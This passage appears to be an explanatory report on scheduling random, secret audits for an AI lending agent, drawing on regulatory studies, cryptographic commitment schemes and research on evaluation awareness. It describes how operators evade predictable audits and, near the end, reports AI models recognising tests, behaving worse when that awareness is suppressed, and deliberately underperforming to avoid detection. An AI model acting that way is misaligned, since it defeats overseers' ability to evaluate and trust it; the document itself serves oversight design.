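The Chilean study was a randomised trial, so it is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the nursing home and air pollution studies. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries authority to randomise which markets received inspections, how often, and whether the schedule was predictable. An earlier draft of their paper, *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), reports that hake sales fell twice as much in markets with inspections or a consumer information campaign as in those with neither.

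Predictable inspections became less effective over time, as sellers learned the schedule and moved their sales to other days and markets. Surprisingly, frequent inspections worked less well than infrequent ones, because sellers who saw more inspectors learned faster what inspectors checked. They hid the fish, or kept it on ice and claimed to have bought it in August, when it was legal.

The authors' model explains why this can happen. A seller who breaks the ban gains from taking precautions when

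θ × *F* × *g* > *c*

Here θ is the seller's estimate of the chance of an inspection that day, *F* is the fine, *g* is the chance that the precautions fool the inspector, and *c* is the cost of the precautions. The seller learns from each inspection, so *g* rises with the number of visits. In the earlier lending example, a careless day costs the operator an average of $1,000 in penalties. If disguising careless loans costs $200 a day, the disguise is worthwhile once it fools the auditor in more than one audit in five.

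In the nursing home simulation, by contrast, more inspections always save more lives. Homes in that model can't discover new ways to fool inspectors, whereas the fish sellers did. Which result applies to the lending agent depends on how much each audit reveals. If the auditor always recalculates income and never reads the refusal letters, the operator will eventually notice. Varying some of the checks as well as the dates makes what the operator learns from one audit less useful for predicting the next.

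### Escaping with a smaller sample

In the simulation by Burnat and Davidson described earlier, secret audit dates let the auditor catch a firm that had to guess them. In all 30 runs, the auditor also caught a firm that overstated its figure every round, after 1.3 rounds on average. But being caught didn't change either firm's behaviour, so the firm that always cheated misreported just as much in unaudited rounds as a firm that knew the schedule.

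A firm can also escape by reporting on fewer cases. The auditor in the simulation allows for chance, so it flags a report only when the gap between the reported and true figures exceeds

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the reported figure and *n* is the number of cases behind it. With *p* at 50 percent and 1,000 cases, the margin is 3.1 percentage points, so an overstatement of five points stands out. With 100 cases, the margin widens to 9.8 points and the same overstatement looks like bad luck. Burnat and Davidson tested a firm that cut its sample in this way against three different audit schedules, and the auditor never caught it. Auditing every round wouldn't have helped either, because the margin would have been just as wide each time.

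The remedy is a minimum sample size. When the auditor also flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases, it caught the firm at the first audit. A firm that reported on exactly 500 cases would have a margin of 4.4 points, still too narrow to hide a five-point overstatement. However, a minimum also flags firms that honestly have few cases.

The lending agent's auditor picks its own 300 files, so the operator can't choose a smaller sample. But the operator could claim that 200 of them are incomplete or lost. Even with the limit lowered to five errors for the remaining 100 files, an agent with a 4 percent error rate would fail much less often than with all 300. The audit rules should therefore require all 300 files and count an unexplained missing file as an error. For a new type of loan with only 80 applications a month, the auditor can combine several months of files instead of failing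 the agent for having too few.

### What carries over to software

Nursing homes, polluters and fish sellers all adjusted to the inspections they expected, and there is no obvious reason a lender would behave differently. But people made the decisions in all these cases, so the studies are not evidence about AI models that change their own behaviour when they recognise a test.

Software can change much faster than a nursing home. Hiring and training nurses takes time, and Gandhi and colleagues estimate that the cost of changing effort suddenly carries more than ten times the weight of the ordinary rising cost of effort. A home with a fixed inspection date therefore starts improving in advance, and its patients get some benefit. An operator, however, can tighten the lending agent's affordability checks with one edit to a settings file and undo it that evening. Predictable audits are therefore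 likely to do more damage with software than the nursing home figures suggest, at least where the audit tests the agent's behaviour on the day of the audit.

However, the lending agent's auditor can sample the whole month from a complete log, whereas a nursing home inspector can't observe last month's care. The lending audit's date therefore matters mainly for what the log doesn't capture, such as how the agent responds to a live test.

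The 10 percent gain from unpredictable timing may not carry over at all. In nursing homes, a small risk of inspection produces a fair amount of effort and each increase in risk adds less, so spreading the risk evenly raises average effort. A lender may instead be either careful or careless, with little in between. If a failed audit in the earlier example cost only $20,000, a careless day would save $1,000 and add an average of $667 in penalties, so the operator would be careless every day. If it knew the audit date, it would at least be careful that day.

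Audit results also go out of date differently for nursing homes and lending agents. In the nursing home model, differences in the part of quality that changes over time fade slowly, with about half remaining after 13 weeks. A lending agent that nobody updates may behave in much the same way for months unless its applicants change, but a new version can immediately make last week's audit worthless. The auditor could also check the agent after every major update, but those checks can't replace random audits because the operator decides when to release updates and would know when the checks were coming.

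## Choosing the intervals between audits

Random audit dates make it harder for an operator to time its behaviour around them, but they also lengthen the average wait before an audit finds an accidental fault. How much randomness the lender's oversight body should want depends on which problem is worse and how much the operator loses if it fails an audit.

### Four schedules with the same average

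All four schedules in the table give the lending agent an audit every 30 days on average, or about 12 a year. They differ in the hazard rate, which *t* days after an audit is

*h*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) / (1 − *F*(*t*))

Here *f*(*t*) is the chance per day that the gap ends on day *t*, and 1 − *F*(*t*) is the chance that it has lasted that long.

| Schedule | Hazard rate | Safe days after each audit | Longest gap |
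|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: every 30th day | Zero, then certain on day 30 | 29 | 30 days |
| Jittered: any gap from 25 to 35 days, all equally likely | Zero for 25 days, then 1/(35 − *t*) a day | 25 | 35 days |
| Exponential: the same chance every day | 1/30 a day throughout | None | No limit |
| Exponential with limits: nothing for 5 days, then the same chance every day until day 90 | Zero for 5 days, then 1/26 a day, then certain on day 90 | 5 | 90 days |

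Under the jittered schedule, the operator can't tell whether the next audit will come on day 26 or day 34, but it knows that there will be no audit in the first 25 days, five-sixths of the average gap. After that, the hazard rate starts at 10 percent a day, reaches 20 percent by day 30 and keeps rising. The operator can therefore cheat for 25 days and then tighten the agent's checks until the audit is over.

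The oversight body could instead set audits for day 30, day 60 and so on, then randomly move each one by up to five days in either direction. The safe period after an audit, when no other audit can occur, then varies between 20 and 30 days, but an operator that knows the calendar can work out its length after every audit.

The exponential schedule is in effect the daily 1-in-30 draw described earlier. No day is safe from an audit, but about 15 percent of the gaps between audits are shorter than five days and about 5 percent are longer than 90. A new audit within five days is mostly wasted, because the auditor needs 150 hours to read the 300 files from the last one and may not have finished. A gap of more than 90 days leaves at least 180,000 decisions unaudited, and there is about a 46 percent chance that at least one of the next 12 gaps will be that long.

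The schedule with limits prevents very short and very long intervals between audits, but it gives the operator five safe days when no audit can happen. The upper limit of 90 days adds no more safe days, because the operator's risk of being audited never falls as day 90 approaches.

### How randomness delays the discovery of faults

Suppose a bad data feed starts to corrupt the agent's decisions at a random moment, and nobody notices until the next audit. If audits are always 30 days apart, the fault is equally likely to start at any point between two audits, so it goes unnoticed for an average of 15 days.

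When the gaps between audits are irregular, a fault is more likely to start in a long gap than in a short one because long gaps cover more days. If the gaps alternate between 10 and 50 days, the average gap is still 30 days. But five faults in six will start in a 50-day gap, on average 25 days before the next audit, and one in six will start in a 10-day gap, on average five days before it. The average time from a fault to the next audit is therefore 21.7 days.

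The same reasoning works for any schedule. The chance that a fault starts in a gap of length *x* is proportional to *x* times the share of gaps with that length, and the average wait within such a gap is *x*/2. Averaging over all the gaps gives

average wait = E[*X*²] / (2 × E[*X*])

where *X* is the length of a gap and E means the average. This equals half the mean gap plus the variance divided by twice the mean, so irregularity always adds to the wait.

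When audits are 30 days apart on average, the average wait for the next audit is 15 days with the fixed schedule, 15.1 with the jittered one, 30 with the exponential, and about 23.5 with the exponential with limits. If the fault doubles the agent's error rate from 2 to 4 percent, the agent makes about 600 extra errors in 15 days and 1,200 in 30.

An audit can also miss the fault. An agent with a 4 percent error rate fails the 300-file audit 65.7 percent of the time, so the first failure takes about one and a half audits on average. This adds roughly 16 days to the average delay under any of the four schedules. The actual delay is longer because the first audit after the fault begins includes some files from before it.

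The oversight body could cut the exponential schedule's wait to 15 days by auditing twice as often, but staff would then spend about 3,650 hours a year reading instead of about 1,800. For sudden faults, the live monitoring described earlier would probably take less work.

Fixed audit dates lose their advantage when an operator can choose when to cheat. If it starts right after an audit, the next one is 30 days away on average under all four schedules, but under the fixed schedule the operator can stop on day 29, the day before the next audit.

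### What it takes to deter cheating

Under a constant hazard rate, cheating doesn't pay if

hazard rate × detection chance × penalty ≥ daily gain from cheating

The left side is the average penalty that one day of cheating adds. The earlier example balanced a gain of $1,000 a day against a penalty of $30,000 at a hazard rate of 1 in 30, but it assumed that an audit always catches carelessness.

Suppose the auditor gives the agent 300 test applications on the audit day, and careless lending raises the agent's error rate from 2 to 4 percent. A careless agent then fails 65.7 percent of audits, while a careful one fails 4.1 percent. Carelessness adds 61.6 percentage points to the chance of failing, so the break-even penalty is $1,000 × 30 / 0.616, or about $48,700. Dividing by 0.657 instead gives about $45,700, which is slightly too low because it ignores the penalties a careful operator pays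 for false failures.

The condition has to hold every day. Under the jittered schedule, the hazard rate is zero for 25 days, so no penalty deters carelessness in that time, and the operator gains $25,000 a cycle from it. Under the schedule with limits, the operator gains $5,000 a cycle before an audit becomes possible. After that, the schedule's slightly higher hazard rate means that a penalty of about $42,200 is enough to deter carelessness.

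A constant hazard rate is also the cheapest way to meet the condition. The operator can profit on any day when the rate is below the required level. When the rate is above that level, the oversight body is paying for audits that add nothing to deterrence. The choice of schedule hardly matters for an operator that is careless every day, because it pays the same average penalty under all four schedules.

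These calculations assume that every failure is equally serious, which is not true under a consecutive-failure rule. They also assume that the auditor tests the agent on the day of the audit instead of sampling a complete log.

The oversight body can also raise the hazard rate by running smaller audits more often. In each row of the next table, it uses an average of 10 test applications a day and audits at a constant hazard rate.

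| Test applications per audit | Average gap | Penalty needed | Average time from a fault to a failed audit | False failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 days | $31,300 | 27 days | 1.9 |
| 300 | 30 days | $48,700 | 46 days | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 days | $106,400 | 103 days | 0.1 |

For the same amount of testing, small audits deter more and find faults sooner. But a sound agent fails nearly two of them a year, so they are attractive only if a single failure has modest consequences. This comparison does not include the fixed cost of setting up each audit.

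### When regular reviews work better

The deterrence condition treats each day separately, but careful work today can still matter weeks later. A well-tested credit model, for example, stays sound for some time after the testing stops. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, build this into a model of a regulator and a firm. The firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. An inspection reveals the current quality to the public, and the firm earns more when the public thinks well of it. The firm makes its full effort if, at every moment between inspections,

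E[e^(−(*r* + λ)*T*)] ≥ *q*

*T* is the time until the next inspection, *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ is the rate at which quality changes, and *q* is a threshold that rises with the cost of effort. The left side measures how much of today's effort will still count when the inspector arrives.

If the value of a day's care fades at 2 percent a day, *r* + λ is 0.02. With a constant hazard rate of 1 in 30 per day, the left side is 0.625 every day. With a fixed 30-day gap, it is 0.55 just after an inspection and rises to 1 just before the next. Raising that minimum to 0.625 requires an inspection every 23.5 days, or 28 percent more inspections. If the value fades at 20 percent a day, the fixed gap has to shrink to 9.7 days to match the random schedule, which triples the number of inspections. Fixed dates therefore compare worst with random ones where behaviour is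 easiest to change, as it is with software.

A regulator may inspect firms to learn their quality as well as to encourage effort, for example to help parents choose between schools. A second inspection soon after the first would teach the regulator very little. Its uncertainty grows with time, so evenly spaced inspections are more informative than randomly timed ones. Varas and colleagues find that fixed reviews are best when information is the main concern, and that a constant hazard rate is best when the main concern is effort.

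When both matter, the best schedule can be a mixture. After each inspection the firm gets a "holiday" with no inspections. On the day the holiday ends, the regulator inspects with a set probability, and if it doesn't, it inspects at a constant hazard rate from then on. In the example with care fading at 2 percent a day, a five-day holiday would be followed by a 17.5 percent chance of an inspection on day five, and then a rate of 1 in 30 a day. The average gap would be 29.7 days, so the holiday would require less than 1 percent more inspections. The lender's schedule with limits lacks the extra chance on day five, so its incentive just after an audit is slightly too weak, at 0.60 against the required 0.625.

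Varas and colleagues cite aircraft safety checks, which US rules require at set intervals, as a case where information matters most. Their example of a case where effort matters most is restaurant hygiene inspections. But the value of spacing inspections out may be small in practice, as it was in the nursing-home simulation.

Reputation is the firm's only incentive in the model, which has no fines or shutdowns. Varas and colleagues expect that adding other incentives would favour fixed dates, because the firm would be less tempted to slack. This matters for the lender because shutting down a lending agent is a severe penalty. The deterrence condition leads to the same conclusion. If a failed audit cost the operator $1 million, one surprise audit every 616 days would be enough to deter careless lending, and the oversight body could time all its other audits to find faults quickly.

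### Whether the auditor will keep to a random schedule

In that model, inspections are never wrong and the regulator always follows its own schedule. The second assumption is doubtful. If the lender has a good record, the auditor expects to spend 150 hours finding nothing, and could easily skip the audit and let everyone assume that the random draw hadn't picked that day.

*Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) studies an inspector who can't make a binding promise to inspect. The firm in the model knows whether it is complying and reports its own breaches. While it reports compliance, it pays nothing but faces inspections, with the largest possible fine if one shows that the report is false. While it reports a breach, it pays a continuing fine and isn't inspected. It also pays a one-off fine when the breach begins, reduced for early disclosure so that the firm doesn't wait in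 the hope of fixing the problem before an inspection.

A fixed interval works best for this inspector. If the inspector misses a date, the firm notices at once, concludes that nobody is watching and stops complying. The inspector keeps to the schedule to avoid this. Under a random schedule, the firm can't tell a skipped inspection from a long gap that occurred by chance. The inspector then needs some other strong reason not to skip, and this cancels any gain from being unpredictable.

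It is the lack of commitment, and not the self-reporting, that makes fixed dates best. Achim and Knoepfle show that an inspector who can commit spends less with random inspections at a constant hazard rate of

*m* = *r* × *B*₀ / (*B* − *B*₀)

Here *r* is the discount rate, *B* is the largest loss the inspector can impose on the firm, and *B*₀ is the smallest loss that could make the firm comply even if the inspector could always see whether it was complying. If *r* is 10 percent a year and *B* is 10 percent above *B*₀, the inspector comes once a year on average. If *B* is 20 percent above *B*₀, an average of one visit every two years is enough.

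Self-reporting strengthens the case for random dates, because an inspector who already knows the firm's condition doesn't need regular visits to learn it. But the lender can report only the faults it knows about, so it wouldn't report the bad data feed in the earlier example, which nobody has noticed.

Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make a random schedule credible. One is to have audits scheduled by a body that doesn't bear their cost, so it has no reason to skip one. In German banking supervision, for example, the European Central Bank or the regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out. The other is for an inspector with many firms to visit a fixed share of them each year and publish the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database covered more than 44,000 inspected facilities in the year to April 2021, so a sudden drop in inspections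 would be easy to see.

A regulator that oversees 200 lenders could promise to audit a certain number each month without saying which. An internal audit unit with a single lending agent can't do this, but it can still have one person draw the audit dates and a separate team, with its own budget, carry out the audits.

The best timing also depends on the kind of work. Achim and Knoepfle cite a related model, in which the inspector can commit to an inspection plan, where random inspections give the best incentives for avoiding a breakdown and predictable ones for achieving a breakthrough. In a maintenance job, carelessness may cause a breakdown that ends the project early. A careless worker may not expect to last until a fixed inspection months away, but can still be deterred by the chance of an inspection tomorrow. In a research job, carelessness delays the breakthrough and prolongs the project,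 so a fixed review date can deter a careless researcher, who expects to still be there when it comes.

Running the lending agent is mostly maintenance, because the operator's task is to keep errors low and avoid critical failures. If the lender also pays a team to develop a better credit model, progress reviews at fixed times would suit that team.

### Random audits in proposals for AI agents

Two proposals from 2026 apply random audits to AI agents, though neither includes a consecutive-failure rule. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, would limit what an agent can do in a market according to how well it follows constraints, resists fabricated claims and responds to ethical challenges. An agent with better results could sign larger contracts or hand work to other agents. At each time step, the agent faces a spot audit with probability

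*p* = 1 − e^(−μ × time since the last audit)

where μ is higher for agents with more permissions. An agent that fails drops at once to the level its new scores support.

Baxi argues that agents can't predict these audits, but the formula makes them partly predictable. The probability is close to zero just after an audit and rises with every step. If each step is a day and μ gives an average gap of 30 days, the chance of an audit is about 0.2 percent on day 1, 5 percent on day 30 and 10 percent on day 60. The chance of an audit in the first week is about 5 percent, compared with 21 percent under a constant hazard rate. With the break-even penalty of $48,700 from the lending example, careless lending would be profitable for the first 19 days after every audit.

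The formula may be misapplied, since the same expression gives the probability that an audit has already happened by a given time when the hazard rate is a constant μ. A constant hazard rate requires the same audit probability at every step, regardless of the time since the last audit. One advantage of the rising version is that the average wait between an accidental fault and the next audit is about 19 days instead of 30.

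Baxi also reduces each agent's certified scores over time, multiplying them by e^(−λ × time since certification). When a score falls below the level a task requires, the agent needs a new audit to keep its access, which works like a maximum gap between audits. For example, if an agent scores 0.9 on a test with a threshold of 0.8, and scores fade at 0.2 percent a day, it has to be audited again after 59 days. Its operator can calculate that date in advance, so the fading scores limit how old a certificate can get but do little to deter cheating in the meantime.

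Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works in practice. Baxi proves several of its properties under idealised assumptions and says it still needs a simulation or a pilot.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes a control system for personal AI agents that keep the same identity and memory for months. The system gives an agent computing resources and permissions according to its verified results, and can withdraw them after a failure. Its audit scheduler chooses which kinds of check to pay for from a limited budget, so as to maximise

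1 − Π(1 − *s*ₖ)

where *s*ₖ is the chance that check *k* catches a false claim and Π means that the terms are multiplied together. For example, if one check catches half of all false claims and an independent check catches 40 percent, together they catch 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70 percent. Su shows that the share of claims that are false can then be at most 30 percent, as long as getting caught costs the agent at least as much as it stood to gain.

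The scheduler also selects at random which claims to check because, in Su's view, an agent that games audits can treat predictable ones as if they didn't exist. Choosing claims at random is different from choosing audit dates at random. The lender's auditor already does something similar when it picks 300 files that the operator can't predict, and it could use Su's formula to decide whether to spend its next hour on refusal letters or income checks.

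Su tested the system in a simulation with 3,000 tasks per run, but didn't isolate the effect of random selection by comparing random audits with predictable ones. With a fixed prompt, 33.3 percent of the successes the agent claimed were false. The full system reduced this to 11.5 percent. Without verification it was 13.7 percent, so most of the improvement came from other parts, such as giving harder tasks to stronger models.

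Su also ran an experiment with two real language models on 60 tasks, for 240 runs. It tested whether persuasive prompts or extra computing resources improved the results, and it did not include random audits. The models made almost no false claims, at most 1.7 percent in any group, so audits would have had very little cheating to deter.

### A rule for choosing a schedule

The oversight body doesn't have to make a single schedule do everything. It can hold some audits on a regular calendar to find accidental faults, and others by surprise, at a constant hazard rate, to deter cheating. The deterrence condition gives the number of surprise audits it needs:

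surprise audits per day = daily gain from cheating / (added chance of failing × penalty)

The rest of the audit budget can be used for audits on fixed dates. The table shows this split for the lending agent, with 12 audits a year in total, a gain of $1,000 a day and a 61.6 percent added chance of failing.

| Cost of a failed audit to the operator | Surprise audits | Calendar audits | Average wait for an accidental fault |
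|---|---|---|---|
| $48,700 | Every 30 days on average | None | 30 days |
| $100,000 | Every 62 days on average | Every 58 days | 22 days |
| $200,000 | Every 123 days on average | Every 40 days | 18 days |

With a penalty of $200,000, combining calendar and surprise audits gives the lender most of the speed of a fixed schedule. It also leaves no safe days, because a surprise audit can come the day after a calendar one. The surprise audits should test the agent's live behaviour, while the calendar audits can sample the complete log. If the log is incomplete or the operator can edit it, the oversight body should move more of the budget to surprise audits.

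Randomly shifting scheduled audits by a few days takes almost no effort and stops the operator from preparing for a particular day, but the oversight body shouldn't count it as deterrence. If the body can run only one kind of audit, the exponential schedule with limits is the best compromise of the four. Whether it runs one kind or more, it may want to audit more often for a while after a failure.

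The daily gain from cheating is the least certain number in the calculation, because the operator knows it and the oversight body has to guess. If careless lending is worth $2,000 a day rather than $1,000, the lender needs twice as many surprise audits. Even at $1,000 a day, if a failed audit costs the lender less than $48,700, no arrangement of these 12 audits will make every day of careless lending unprofitable. The oversight body would then need more audits, a more accurate test or a heavier penalty.

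## Keeping audits secret and unrecognised

A surprise audit deters cheating only if the operator can't find out the date and the agent can't tell the auditor's test applications from real ones. Keeping the date secret mostly requires managing people and paperwork, with some help from cryptography. Hiding a test from the agent is harder, and newer AI models are better at recognising tests than older ones.

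### How audit dates leak

The accounting firm KPMG obtained its regulator's inspection plans in 2015, 2016 and 2017. The regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects a selection of US accounting firms' audits and keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits. KPMG then hired a member of the board's inspection staff, who brought the list of planned inspections with him. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes these events, and KPMG admitted the facts in it.

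In March 2016, an inspector at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) phoned a former colleague at KPMG with the names of 13 clients whose audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its reports on these clients, but its staff could still edit the supporting files, which stay open for 45 days after a report. They reviewed the files of seven banks and proposed changes. That year the inspectors had no criticism of how KPMG checked banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area where they had often found fault. After the leak came to light, the board inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in the work on loan allowances at six of them. The comparison is rough because the banks were different, but the leak had probably hidden a common problem.

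An earlier SEC announcement, *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), alleged that the inspector was looking for a job at KPMG when he leaked the names. The scheme ended in 2017, after a warning about an upcoming inspection made a KPMG partner suspicious.

An operator can also learn a lot about an upcoming audit without anyone breaking the rules. Relias Media's *JCAHO's one concession* describes the "random" inspections once used by the body that accredits US hospitals. Hospitals got short notice, knew that any visit would come about 18 months into the cycle, and could guess the topics from the previous year's common problems.

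The table lists the clues that could give away an audit of the lending agent.

| Clue | What the operator notices | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data requests | The auditor asks for files a week before the audit | The operator sends the complete log every night, audit or no audit |
| Auditor accounts | A dormant login becomes active | The auditor logs in every day, or works on a copy outside the lender's systems |
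| Travel | Hotel bookings and requests for visitor passes | The auditor works remotely, or staff learn their destination that morning |
| Unusual test cases | Invented applicants with round incomes or a shared address | The auditor adapts real past applications and submits them at a normal pace |
| Staff contacts | A friend or a job applicant mentions the date | Few people know the date, and inspectors must wait before joining a firm they inspected |
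| Familiar topics | The auditor always checks last year's problems | The auditor picks some of the checks at random |

Test applications take the most work. The lender will request a credit report for each applicant, so a credit bureau has to help create a believable credit history. The auditor must also withdraw any approved application before the lender pays out. If the auditor asks the lender's payments team to block the money instead, the whole team will know that an audit is under way.

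### A secret schedule that others can check

Secrecy makes it easy for an auditor to play favourites. The auditor can skip a friendly lender for six months and say that the random draw never picked that lender. It can prevent suspicion of this by committing to a schedule in advance without revealing it.

The method uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. The same data always produces the same string, and changing one character produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the data. The auditor then follows four steps:

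1. It publishes the rule for turning a secret number, the seed, into audit dates.
2. It generates a random seed 256 bits long and publishes the seed's hash.
3. Each morning, it hashes the seed together with the date and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 1/30, there is an audit that day.
4. At the end of the year, it reveals the seed. Anyone can check it against the published hash, recompute the dates and compare them with the audits that took place.

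The seed has to be long. If it were a six-digit number, the operator could hash all one million possibilities, find the one that matches and work out the year's audit dates. If the auditor hashed only a list of dates, the operator could also find them by guessing likely lists and hashing each one.

Revealing the seed also helps with the commitment problem described in the previous section, because it exposes any skipped audit, though up to a year late.

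However, the auditor can still try one seed after another before publishing the hash, until it finds one that spares a favoured lender. With a 1-in-30 chance of an audit each day, about one seed in 21 gives no audit in the first 90 days. About one in 237,000 gives none all year, and a laptop could find such a seed in seconds.

### Beacons and verifiable random functions

A public randomness beacon prevents this. It publishes a new random number at fixed times for anyone to use. NIST has run a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute. Users have to trust NIST not to look at the numbers early. Another beacon, drand, combines contributions from many organisations, so no single member can predict or choose the result.

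A beacon alone is a poor way to schedule live tests. If the draw depends only on that morning's beacon value, the operator can work out the result as soon as the auditor can. The operator then has a few hours' notice, which is enough time to tighten the agent's checks.

The auditor can instead hash its secret seed together with each morning's beacon value. It chose the seed before the beacon values existed, so trying out different seeds would have gained it nothing. The operator sees the beacon value but can't compute the draw without the seed. Not even the auditor knows on Monday whether Tuesday's draw will trigger an audit, so an insider has no list of dates to leak. If the seed leaks, the operator still learns each result only on the day. However, staff must be ready to start an audit any morning. An auditor that needs time to prepare could hold each audit three days after the draw that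 triggers it, but a leak could then give the operator three days' warning.

A verifiable random function, which Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced in 1999, lets the auditor prove each draw separately. The auditor keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key before the first draw. Each morning, it uses the secret key to turn the beacon value into a random-looking number and a proof. Anyone can check the proof with the public key, and only one number will pass for each beacon value, so the auditor can't substitute a more convenient one. When the auditor starts an audit, it can immediately prove to the lender that the draw chose that day. With a hashed seed, the lender has to wait until the end of the year for proof, because revealing the seed earlier would let the lender compute all the remaining draws.

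| Method | What the operator can learn early | How the auditor could favour a lender | When others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed seed | Nothing, unless the seed or the dates leak | By trying many seeds, or by skipping an audit | At the end of the year |
| Beacon alone | Each draw, as soon as the auditor knows it | By skipping an audit | The same day |
| Hashed seed and daily beacon | Nothing, unless the seed leaks | By skipping an audit | At the end of the year |
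| Verifiable random function and daily beacon | Nothing, unless the key leaks | By skipping an audit | When the auditor publishes that day's proof |

Under the last method, the auditor should also publish proofs for the days without an audit, perhaps a week later. Otherwise it could skip an audit without anyone finding out. A regulator that oversees 200 lenders should fix each lender's odds of being audited before the beacon value appears. It can give riskier lenders higher odds. To keep the odds secret, it can add a random number to the list of odds and publish only a hash of the result, so that lenders can't work out the list by guessing.

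An auditor can follow the draw perfectly and still favour a lender by judging its files leniently. Cryptography can't detect that, but a second auditor who rereads some of the files might.

### Auditing decisions after the fact

An auditor can avoid many of these problems by checking decisions that the agent has already made. The agent then has no test to recognise, and the operator can't improve those decisions afterwards. The operator might still improve the record, as KPMG's staff tried to do while their files were open. KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days of issuing a report. A lending agent can seal each record almost immediately.

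One way to seal a log is to include in each record the hash of the record before it. If the operator later edits a refusal, that record's hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The operator sends the latest hash to the oversight body each night. Any later change to those records will produce a hash that doesn't match the one the oversight body holds.

A beacon can then choose the 300 files. Suppose the month's log has 60,000 numbered records. The auditor and the operator agree on a time after the last nightly hash and use the beacon value published then. The auditor hashes that value together with the number 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. It divides each result by 60,000 and uses the remainder to pick a file, skipping repeats until it has 300. The operator couldn't have known which files to clean up before sealing the log, and the auditor can't favour or punish a lender by choosing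 easy or hard files. The beacon value can be public here because the decisions have already been made.

Sealing protects a record from later changes but doesn't make it true. The operator could log a false income check at the time of the decision, or leave out the application. The auditor still needs the bank records and serial numbers described earlier to find these cases.

The log also covers only situations that have come up. If nobody submitted a forged payslip last month, the log won't show how the agent handles one. It won't show whether the agent obeys an order to stop either, unless someone gave one. And an older version of the agent may have made last month's decisions. To answer these questions, the auditor needs live tests, which the agent may recognise as tests.

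### When a system behaves differently under test

Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The cars ran their pollution controls in full during a test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Surprise test dates wouldn't have helped, because the laboratory test followed a known routine. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. US regulators made the case public in September 2015.

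Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to distinguish tests from real use, but an AI model may learn to do this without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability in AI models "evaluation awareness".

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a paper from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live service. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

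The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested had the company's highest score. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

The exact ranking is less certain than the general level. Differences in which model wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11.25 percent of the variation in how test-like they seemed, which can change the ranking. The transcripts came from public sources, so they may not resemble any one company's traffic. Because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, their results show whether a model can recognise a test, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

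The UK institute also measured how often models mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company, with another model playing the users and the computer system. The scenarios gave the models chances to sabotage safety research. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7 percent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 percent. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the testers couldn't read its reasoning. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models.

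Souly and colleagues then tried to separate two things that might reveal a test, an unrealistic setting and an unusual task. They took real coding sessions by the institute's staff and ran the same kinds of task in their simulator. When three of the models compared a simulated session with a real one, most did no better than guessing, and the best picked out the simulation 62 percent of the time. But the models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high.

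This is fairly good news for the lender's auditor, because most of its test applications can be as ordinary as the real ones. A test of how the agent responds to a shutdown order is harder to disguise. However, neither study tested loan decisions or newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether models act on what they recognise

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of bad behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Most other test results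 changed little. The commentator thezvi quotes these findings in *Claude Opus 4.6* alongside another possible explanation. The model may spot misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, in which case it would also do this in real use.

A model that recognises a test can also misjudge what the testers want. OpenAI gives an example on its page about metagaming, which means reasoning about how one will be graded. In a test where the right response is to refuse a dangerous instruction, the model may realise that it is being tested but conclude that it should always obey. It would then appear to behave worse in the test than it does in use.

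Testers can't rely on models to reveal when they suspect they're being tested. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report published with the model, describes significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model doesn't always put into words. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and sometimes avoided detection by deliberately underperforming. Much of that evidence comes from tests in which researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, so it is better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it usually does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

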